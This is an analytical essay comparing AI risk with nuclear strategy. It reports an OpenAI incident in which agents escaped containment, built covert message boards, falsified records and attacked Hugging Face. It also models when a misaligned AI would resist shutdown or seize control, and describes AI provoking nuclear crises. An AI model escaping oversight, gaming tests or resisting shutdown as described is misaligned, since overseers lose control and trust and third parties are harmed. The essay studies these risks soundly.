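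These tests measure what models can do when researchers ask them to, not how often they would do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps triggered an alarm. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

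Reading the chain of thought is central to OpenAI's plan after the incident, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published less than three months later, concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. AI developers will therefore have to retest their monitors with every new model, whereas engineers at a nuclear base can expect a good lock to work about as well on next year's warhead.

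### A warhead doesn't learn

Perrow and the high-reliability theorists studied machines that did not look for ways around their safeguards, whereas OpenAI's agents built a new message board within days of losing the old one. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If a safeguard stops an agent 99.9 per cent of the time, and 1,200 agents each try once, independently, to get past it, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If that agent tells the others how, the safeguard may stop working against all of them.

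The agents may also have learned from the failure faster than OpenAI did. The agents that built the second message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. Wiping the first board removed the messages but not what the model had learned from using it. An organisation that lets a near miss continue during training therefore risks teaching its AI to repeat it. By contrast, the American air defence command's computers did not become more likely to repeat their mistake after exercise data got into the live warning system in 1979.

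Adaptation can also make an accident harder to investigate. The agents tried to alter records of their actions because they thought the scoring program would read those records. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors use, and that the agents were open about these attempts in their written reasoning. Investigators may not be able to rely on that openness with later models.

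Unlike a faulty valve, an AI agent can object, which is one reason for optimism. Some agents recognised what was happening and refused to take part, and one told the others it was refusing because the attack was unethical and outside its task. Better training might make such refusals more common, though in this case they did not stop the attack.

AI developers can also learn from far more failures than the nuclear forces could. Hundreds of millions of people use their products and report faults, most of which do little harm. Researchers can rerun accidents too. OpenAI turned the incident into a test and compared how often agents broke into other systems under different instructions. Nuclear forces could not rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see whether better checklists would have helped. A developer that sees thousands of small failures can find out whether a remedy works much sooner than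 a nuclear force could.

But those small failures have to resemble the large ones for developers to learn how to prevent them. The public uses released models with their safeguards on, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had fewer safeguards and mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Complaints about a flattering chatbot would not have revealed the message board. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. If so, developers will learn less from the public about the systems that could do the most harm than about other systems.

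### What evidence would decide between the theories?

METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These show that the Hugging Face case was not a freak event, but the count doesn't measure how often incidents happen relative to the amount of work agents do. If incidents double in a year while that work triples, incidents per hour of work fall by a third. To calculate the rate, companies would have to publish how much work their agents do and with what access, as well as how often they misbehave.

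Public databases are a poor substitute because they can include only incidents that companies, victims or journalists reveal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one that includes an AI-written summary of the case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard of them.

A good organisation may report more near misses than a bad one, so these reports need careful reading. AISI published a near miss from its own tests. A mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible, and a model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems. This triggered an alert, and AISI found no damage or leak. High-reliability theorists would expect a careful industry to publish many cases like this while serious accidents become rarer. If serious accidents keep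 happening without earlier reports of near misses, companies are probably missing the warnings or hiding them.

The cause of the next accident will also help show whether AI developers are learning from earlier ones. Impossible tasks contributed to both AISI's near miss and OpenAI's accident, and OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. If impossible tasks cause a similar accident in 2027, the industry will have failed to learn, as the air defence command did when test data entered its live system a second time. If companies eliminate the old causes but accidents continue at the same rate through new combinations of failures, Perrow's theory will look stronger. A long fall in the accident rate while models become more capable would be the best evidence for the optimists. The time between the first sign of trouble and the decision to stop should also fall,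 from weeks in OpenAI's case to close to its 30-minute rule.

Outside audits could supply much of this evidence, but the one in the Hugging Face case had limits. Wijk and colleagues mainly examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so they could not explain why the tests continued despite the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

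METR wants outside experts to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so for now investigators still depend largely on developers inviting them. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again when making some decisions about wording and redaction. Air-crash investigators with a legal right to examine the wreckage do not face this risk, because they do not need the airline's invitation.

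## Can a misaligned AI be deterred or bargained with?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had threatened them or offered them anything to stop. A misaligned AI that could predict people's responses and plan around them would pose a problem closer to the ones Schelling studied. People might then try to influence its choices with threats and deals, as states do with one another.

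### What deterrence needs from its target

Deterrence works only if the target has fairly stable aims, so that a threat made today still matters to it next month. The target must also have something to lose, believe the threat, and expect that holding back will leave it better off. A state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason for restraint. The Soviet government met all these conditions, but a misaligned AI might not meet any of them.

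**Stable aims.** Developers keep retraining their models, which can change the models' aims. A promised reward means little to an AI that expects to have different aims by the time it arrives. Judged by the AI's current aims, the retraining is itself a loss. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. An AI that expects retraining has a reason to act before it happens, and the threat of later punishment may not stop it.

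An AI has no cities or children to threaten, but it can lose the ability to pursue its aims if it is shut down, deleted or retrained. Copying weakens even that threat. An attacker would have to find every copy, just as it would have to find every weapon in the small nuclear arsenal that Waltz described, and if all the copies have the same aims, the AI may not care which one survives.

**Belief in the threat.** Developers control most of what an AI sees, and they often deceive it. Some tests give an AI what looks like an unguarded way out to see whether it will try to escape. Such tests make promises harder to believe, because an AI that has learned to expect them may mistake a real offer for another test. But they help deterrence. If an AI thinks that nine in ten apparent chances to escape are traps, and that it would succeed in half of the real ones, it will put its chance of success at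 5 per cent. A government also cannot threaten an AI that it doesn't know exists, so a model in a hidden data centre may never hear the government's threats or offers.

Salib and Goldstein think deterrence fails mainly because a misaligned AI gets no reward for restraint. By law, a company owns its AI and may delete it at will. It also has a commercial reason to delete a misaligned one, since an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 80 per cent is worth much more than one whose goals overlap by 40 per cent. A misaligned AI that behaves perfectly can therefore expect much the same fate as one that rebels, so threatening to shut it down if it rebels doesn't deter it.

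Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 100 to the AI, shutdown is worth 0, and a rebellion has a 10 per cent chance of success. Rebelling is then worth 10. Continuing to run under human control is worth 50, but the AI thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that people will let it, so obeying is worth 5 and it rebels. If people could convince it that the chance was 50 per cent, obeying would be worth 25 and it would obey. They could instead improve security until a rebellion had less than a 5 per cent chance of success. That would be deterrence by denial, which doesn't require the AI to trust them.

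In principle, people could threaten something worse than shutdown, such as undoing everything the AI had achieved. But carrying out the threat would cost money and gain them nothing once the AI was gone, so the AI might not believe it.

### Why not strike a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, tries to explain why two sides fight instead of agreeing on a split beforehand, even though war destroys some of what they are fighting over. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

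Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to people and AI. Suppose an AI would win a conflict with probability 0.3, the winner would control everything, and the conflict would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake. Fighting is worth:

AI: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Humans: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The AI should accept any share above 0.2, and people should be willing to give up any share below 0.4. Any split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. The AI's share might be computing power to use as it likes.

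This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. Fearon thinks that is reasonable for political leaders, who usually want to keep what they have, but nobody knows whether it would hold for a misaligned AI. Suppose the AI's aims are close to all-or-nothing, so that a share x is worth only x² to it. A share of 0.4 is then worth 0.16, less than the 0.2 it expects from fighting, and there is no deal that both sides would accept. If instead a small share would satisfy most of its aims, so that x is worth √x, it would settle for a share of 0.04. The AI's aims can therefore matter as much as its strength.

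Bargaining also requires a rough balance of power. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI that is too strong for people to simply switch off but too weak to reliably overpower them. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a conflict and would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of what was at stake by fighting, it would accept no deal that left people more than 2 per cent.

The two sides may fail to find a deal that exists because they disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 0.5 and people put them at 0.1, the AI will demand at least 0.4 and people will offer at most 0.2. Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. It is hard to tell from tests how an AI would do in a war, there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and many people may assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool.

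Talking might not help an AI and its developers agree on how strong the AI is. Before the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon points out that Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that might have ruined the plan. An AI that knew of a hole in its developers' security would have the same problem, because if it showed them the hole to prove its strength, they could close it. If it claimed to be strong without proof, they would have reason to doubt it, because a weak AI would gain by bluffing.

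If a conflict did start, it might be hard to limit. Enemies often spare each other's civilians because each has civilians of its own at risk, and they stop at rivers or borders because both sides recognise these as limits. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems something to lose, perhaps by granting them a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. But an AI with its own territory would also be much harder to switch off, so the proposal makes more sense for an AI that people can already no longer control.

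### When the AI is getting stronger

A deal that suits both sides today may collapse if one of them expects to be much stronger tomorrow. Suppose the stakes are worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the AI's chance of victory will rise from 0.3 to 0.8. Once it is stronger, the AI can expect 0.7 from fighting, so it will demand at least that much and leave people with 0.3 at most. People can expect 0.6 if they fight now, so they may choose to do so.

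The AI would promise to accept 0.3 forever, because fighting now is worth only 0.2 to it, and people would agree because they would keep 0.7. But nobody could hold the AI to its promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to a war but cannot trust each other to keep it.

The AI could try to compensate by conceding more while it is weak. Suppose it lets people have everything until it becomes strong, and that whoever wins a war now would control the periods both before and after that point. If people wait, they get 1 in the early period and at most 0.3 afterwards, so waiting is better than fighting only if the early period accounts for at least 43 per cent of the future they care about. An AI that will overtake people within two years cannot offer them enough.

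Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. But Goldstein expects AI to improve in jumps, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow and because AI may help design its successors. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI's capabilities.

Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism lies behind preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over anything that will affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. A dispute over an off switch is of the last kind, because an AI that accepts one has less bargaining power the next time people want something from it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over an AI's freedom to improve itself either, since even limited freedom would shift some power to it. But if gradual shifts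 are manageable, a small and visible improvement might not wreck a deal.

### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it runs. In each period there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. A patience factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period compared with this one. A takeover costs C and removes the risk of shutdown. The two policies are worth:

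Cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − C

The AI's incentive to fight is the value of taking over minus the value of cooperating. If γ, the AI's discount factor, is 0.99 and p, its chance of being shut down in each period, is 1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. The AI therefore gains from a takeover unless it loses more than about 49 periods' reward. If γ is 0.9 and p is 10 per cent, that threshold falls below 4. If γ is 0.5 and p is 50 per cent, the AI would not fight even if it lost nothing by doing so. Short-sighted AI is therefore safer in this model, but companies want agents that can pursue long projects.

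Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends in shutdown. With γ at 0.99 and C at 1, the chance of success that the AI needs depends heavily on how safe it feels under human control:

| Chance of shutdown each period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed to justify a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 1% | 50 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 93% |

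An AI that rarely fears shutdown will rebel only if it is nearly certain to win, so good security and reassurance strengthen each other. But people can give this reassurance only by promising not to switch off an AI they may have good reason to switch off.

Saklakov concludes that almost any misaligned AI would want to prevent its shutdown, drawing on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about goals chosen at random. But developers do not choose goals at random, so the theorem cannot be used to estimate how likely a trained AI is to have a goal that makes it want to prevent shutdown. Saklakov's model is also close to circular in how it treats aligned AI, because it represents alignment as an enormous penalty for taking over, which ensures that an aligned AI never does so.

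Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down preemptively, while the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, peace cannot last. People see that trust may end in a takeover, so they act first, and the AI has no reason to wait. If fighting would leave a trusted AI worse off, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, people trust the AI and it cooperates. In the other, each side expects the other to attack, so people try to shut the AI down and it fights back. The second is much like Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar.

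An AI that prefers peace can still be dangerous if that preference is weak. Suppose cooperating with people who trust it is worth 50 to the AI and a surprise takeover is worth 45. Fighting back against an attempted shutdown is worth 10, and accepting the shutdown is worth 0. The AI will fight if it thinks the chance of a shutdown attempt is above one in three. If a surprise takeover is worth 49 instead, the AI will fight when that chance is above about 9 per cent.

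People may be quicker to act than the AI. Suppose a cooperative AI is worth 100 to them, shutting it down and using something less capable is worth 80, and a takeover is worth −1,000. They should trust the AI only if they put the chance of betrayal below 2 per cent. Schelling's householder risks being shot if he fires, but people who switch off a harmless AI lose only its services, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify a shutdown. An AI that understands this has more reason to expect one. Proof that the AI had nothing to gain by fighting would help, but Saklakov notes that calculating the incentives of a complex AI may be infeasible.

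### Would legal rights lower the fear?

Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to make peace more attractive to both sides. They start, as Root does, with a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves that opponent with nothing, so both sides attack.

The obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted. People could still make the AI work for them all the time, but it would have less to fear. Suppose its work yields 5,000, of which people keep 3,500 and leave it 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. The right can keep the peace only if the total is more than 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people will want more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The right would also keep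 reducing what people get, so the AI would have reason to expect them to repeal it.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 units from a successful attack. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, but peace now leaves both sides better off. Passing the law would also signal that people intended to keep trading.

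Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases were human, and neither could expect to replace the other's labour with copies of itself.

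The figure of 1,667 trades also leaves out impatience. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean more trades were needed, but in this case no number of trades would be enough. Their argument can still hold if the AI makes thousands of trades a day, since each would then be worth only very slightly less than the one before.

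A more serious difficulty is that the winner of a war could also keep producing. If an AI that had defeated humanity could earn 2 per period alone, compared with 3 from trade, peace would take 5,000 periods to match the gains from war. If it could earn 4 alone, peace would never match them. Fearon makes a related point about two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live as neighbours, they cannot rely on punishing betrayal later, because the victim will be dead.

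Salib and Goldstein argue that people could stay useful even to an AI that did everything better. An AI with limited computing power might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing that work itself would take computing power away from more valuable research. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why rich countries trade with poor ones. They acknowledge that it applies only if human labour uses little of whatever the AI is short of. If the AI is short of energy or land, it may value what people use more than their labour.

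*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an online draft that extends the model, shows how much an AI might have to depend on people for peace to be possible. If the AI runs supply chains and power grids but could manage without people, it gets 4,000 from a surprise attack and 3,500 from peace, so it attacks. If it relies on people for maintenance and raw materials, it gets 3,000 from a surprise attack and 4,000 from peace, so peace becomes possible. These payoffs are illustrative, but they suggest that trade protects people only while the AI needs them.

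People might also be unable to bind themselves to a bargain. A later government could cancel the AI's contracts or tax away its property, and the AI would have no vote. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies have no vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end a profitable trade. This reply is fair while the trade is profitable and the AI is no threat. But if people expect the AI to overpower them in two years, a law they can repeal does not remove their motive for preventive war.

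What the AI receives in trade matters too. An AI that receives computing power for its work gets stronger with every trade, so trading may itself help raise its chance of victory from 0.3 to 0.8. People could promise to compensate it later instead, but the AI would then have to trust them for longer. Salib and Goldstein would, however, deny AI the rights to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight and to keep its abilities secret, since each could upset the balance.

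Finally, good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI is sincere. An AI that is weak today and expects to be strong later has reason to cooperate now, whether or not it intends to betray people later. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be sincere or to be waiting to betray them. A sincere AI always behaves well, and a waiting one has a 95 per cent chance of behaving well for a year. After a year of perfect conduct, the chance that the AI is sincere rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. Legal rights might still persuade a waiting AI to keep waiting, which would give people time to find out more about it.

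### An enemy or an insider?

The precautions that guard nuclear weapons work by controlling people. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman points out that AI safety also means controlling a system that "might outfox its creators", and finds no nuclear equivalent to the problem of keeping such a system's aims compatible with a state's. Unlike a warhead, such a system might behave well during an inspection in order to escape afterwards, or persuade a guard to let it out.

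Rehman adds that an enemy could change an AI's aims without meaning to. States may try to mislead each other's AI with false data, and enough of it might erode the safeguards that keep the AI under control. An attack meant to blind a rival's system could make it dangerous to both countries. Rehman suggests that nuclear powers might agree to ban some kinds of tampering.

A misaligned AI would probably start inside a company or government, with passwords, useful work to do and colleagues who trust it. Its employers might not know that its aims differed from theirs. Most of the comparisons so far treat the AI as a hostile state, which is outside the country it threatens and which everyone knows has its own interests. Goldstein considers that a conflict might look more like a civil war than a war between states. For the period before any open conflict, a disloyal employee is an even closer model.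 The officers at Malmstrom who rigged their missiles in 1962 were insiders, and the threat of Soviet retaliation did not stop them.

To control insiders, organisations rely less on threats than on limiting each person's access to what the job requires, keeping records that the person cannot alter, and having two people present for the most dangerous tasks. These measures work by denial and detection, so they don't depend on what the insider wants or believes. They would be useful against an AI whose aims changed every few months, or one that expected to be deleted whatever it did.

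The two-person rule needs changing for AI because two copies of a model have the same faults, and an AI monitor may share the faults of the agent it watches. At least one of the checkers should be a person or a very different system.

In other ways, an AI is easier to investigate than an employee. Developers can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations and search its internal workings for signs of deceit. They can also give it a reason to confess. An AI that admits to having the wrong aims can now expect retraining or deletion, which gives it a strong reason to hide them. A company could promise to store any such model unaltered, and perhaps to run it again once that was safe. Storage is cheap, and a stored model gains no power, so this promise would be easier to keep than most of the bargains that Salib and Goldstein propose. The AI would still have to believe the promise,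 and a company that often lies to its models in tests would have trouble convincing it.

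## What happens when AI systems advise states in a crisis or provoke one?

In nearly every Cold War model of a crisis, the leaders are human, as are the householder and burglar in Schelling's example. The models assume two governments whose leaders interpret each other's moves, fear for their own cities and make their own decisions. An AI could affect such a crisis by advising one of the governments, or by acting as a third party that pushes them both towards war.

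In a 2018 RAND study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts to ask what would happen if leaders came to treat AI as a trusted adviser. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) reports that they thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks. They also thought AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than people, which would make war less likely. Researchers can now test some of these ideas because language models can discuss a crisis at length.

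### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

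Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended move (the signal) and then privately chose its actual move (the action). It chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. Complete surrender scored −95, nuclear signalling such as an alert 125, tactical nuclear use 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The gap between the scores for the signal and the action showed whether a model had bluffed, kept its word or gone further than it had announced. Accidents made 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions one to three steps worse, and the rival could not tell that these were accidents.

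Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. All-out war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure may be too high. It seems to count every game in which a player scored 450 or more, and a threat scores 850 even though nobody fires a weapon. In its reasoning for one such threat, Claude described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

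GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but when there was a deadline it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne suspects that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. An official who tested such a model only on slow-moving crises would be misled about how it behaves in a fast one.

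### When both sides believe the threats

In Payne's results, the pair with the highest mutual credibility, two copies of Claude, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. This seems to contradict what many strategists expect. Deterrence by punishment works only if the other side believes the threat, so they expect a crisis to be stable when both sides' threats are credible, because neither will want to start a conflict if it knows the other will retaliate.

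Schelling's model suggests how this could happen. In the earlier example, a state attacked once it put the chance of its rival attacking above 40 per cent. Suppose the rival gains a reputation for carrying out its threats, which lowers the value of striking it first from 0.8 to 0.6. The threshold rises to 57 per cent, so the reputation helps deter an attack. But if the same reputation convinces the state that the rival is 60 per cent likely to attack anyway, the state strikes first. Schelling recognised that a credible threat brings stability only when the other side also expects to be safe if it holds back.

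The experiment is weak evidence that credibility speeds up escalation, because it includes only three games between copies of the same model:

| Pair | Credibility of both players | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility made a nuclear move first. The two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other highly credible and never went beyond nuclear signalling, so the "first nuclear move" in their game must have been a signal. The same may be true of the Claude game, since one player wrote on turn 5 that both sides had crossed into "nuclear signaling territory". The three games do show that credibility doesn't guarantee restraint. GPT-5.2's opponents believed it would do what it said, and they took advantage when it said it would hold back.

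The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The player who escalated further gained territory, and the game ended as soon as one side's lead was large enough. A player could therefore win with a nuclear strike before its opponent could carry out the retaliation on which Brodie's argument depended, so some of the models' apparent recklessness may have been a sound way to play under these rules.

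### One model, three experiments

The companies have since replaced all three models. The closest study to a replication is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which the model had to advise a real nuclear-armed country. The options ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. Across about 380,000 answers, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these crises, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

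*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found the opposite with a much simpler game. The model advises the only nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest over a resource. Launching wins immediately, and the other side cannot retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in most runs, even when their side was about to win anyway.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the set-up matters:

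| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state that must win in time | Crossed it in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options for a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make one move in a game that a launch wins | 93–100% of runs |

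Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs, but adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The models' inconsistency when only the order of the options changed is harder to defend. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers, so an official who asked once would not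 know which kind was typical.

None of these experiments included people for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments with similar results, including one in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models tended to escalate in several studies, but the rate of nuclear use varies too much with the set-up to predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

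It is also unclear whether a model would treat a real crisis like a game. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Such a refusal would be reassuring in a real crisis, but an official could try to get around it by describing the crisis as a game.

### Would leaders take the advice?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that these experiments give AI a role no leader would give it. Politicians do not let a machine choose Supreme Court justices, and they are even less likely to let one decide on a nuclear launch or to follow its advice against their own judgement. American law calls for a human to stay involved in nuclear decisions. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Swedish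 peace research institute SIPRI (2026) also notes. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI will soon control the launch of nuclear weapons. But a leader who makes the final decision still relies on other people's reports, and AI may have helped to write them. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes such a case. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relies on four people familiar with the episode.

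That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

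That may be an exaggeration, since China might have answered a boarding with a protest. People also caught the mistake, which is consistent with the argument in AI Frontiers. But Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. The number of such reports also matters. If officials catch 95 per cent of dangerous errors, they will miss one every two years on average when there are ten errors a year, and fifty a year when there are a thousand.

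A human check also works only if the person has time and is willing to doubt the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses this case to show the danger of false alarms from AI, but adds that AI might also analyse warning data faster and give leaders more time to decide. That time would be valuable because, according to AI Frontiers, new manoeuvring missiles could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin worry that AI will instead overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, speed up escalation and amplify the blind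 spots in human judgement.

Leaders might also have a reason to give up control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for War on the Rocks, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear launch could make a threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down. They acknowledge that a malfunction could then start a war. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said that humans will stay in control.

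### A third party that wants a crisis

In what strategists call catalytic nuclear war, a third party deliberately draws two nuclear powers into a conflict or worsens an existing crisis between them. In their writings, the third party is usually a smaller nuclear state, an ally that wants a powerful friend to come to its aid, or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) argues that it could also be an AI that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing power. No company could shut down such an AI by switching off one data centre.

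An AI could provoke a crisis between nuclear powers without seeking a nuclear war. If two nuclear powers were about to agree on AI limits that would cut off its supply of chips, it might provoke a crisis between them to try to stop the agreement. It might also set off a crisis while seeking more computing power or an advantage over a rival AI.

The AI system also wouldn't have to break into any nuclear system. It could attack one country's networks and make the other look responsible, or pay a militia to start fighting on a disputed border. In Panda's most elaborate example, it spends years posing online as a human expert on one country's missiles. Journalists cite the expert, and a rival's intelligence agency starts to take notice. In a crisis, the expert publishes false but convincing evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival then thinks it has less warning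 time and puts its forces on higher alert.

An AI would have good reasons to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy the data centres and power stations it runs on. It is therefore unlikely to start one deliberately, but it might still provoke a crisis. Suppose the AI values stopping the agreement at 10 and avoiding a nuclear war at 500, and the crisis carries a 1 per cent risk of war. The expected loss is only 5, so it goes ahead, although people would never accept that risk for so little. An AI that cared about human lives would refuse, and Panda accepts that a reasonably well-aligned one should not cause a nuclear war on purpose. It is uncertain how soon this could become a problem. Panda thinks we are probably getting closer to an AI that can support itself, but not that one is already operating.

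### What the safeguards assume

Existing safeguards are mostly designed for attackers that are governments or groups of people. Coded locks and two-person rules stop people from firing a weapon without permission, but an AI could use forged evidence to persuade those who have permission to fire. Hotlines work only if messages from the other capital are genuine, and Panda suggests an AI might break into a poorly protected network and send false ones. Investigators often ask which government would benefit from an attack, which could lead them to blame the wrong one. Even if they found the AI, a frightened government might believe that its enemy controlled it. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game faced similar uncertainty, and their advice depended on whom they blamed.

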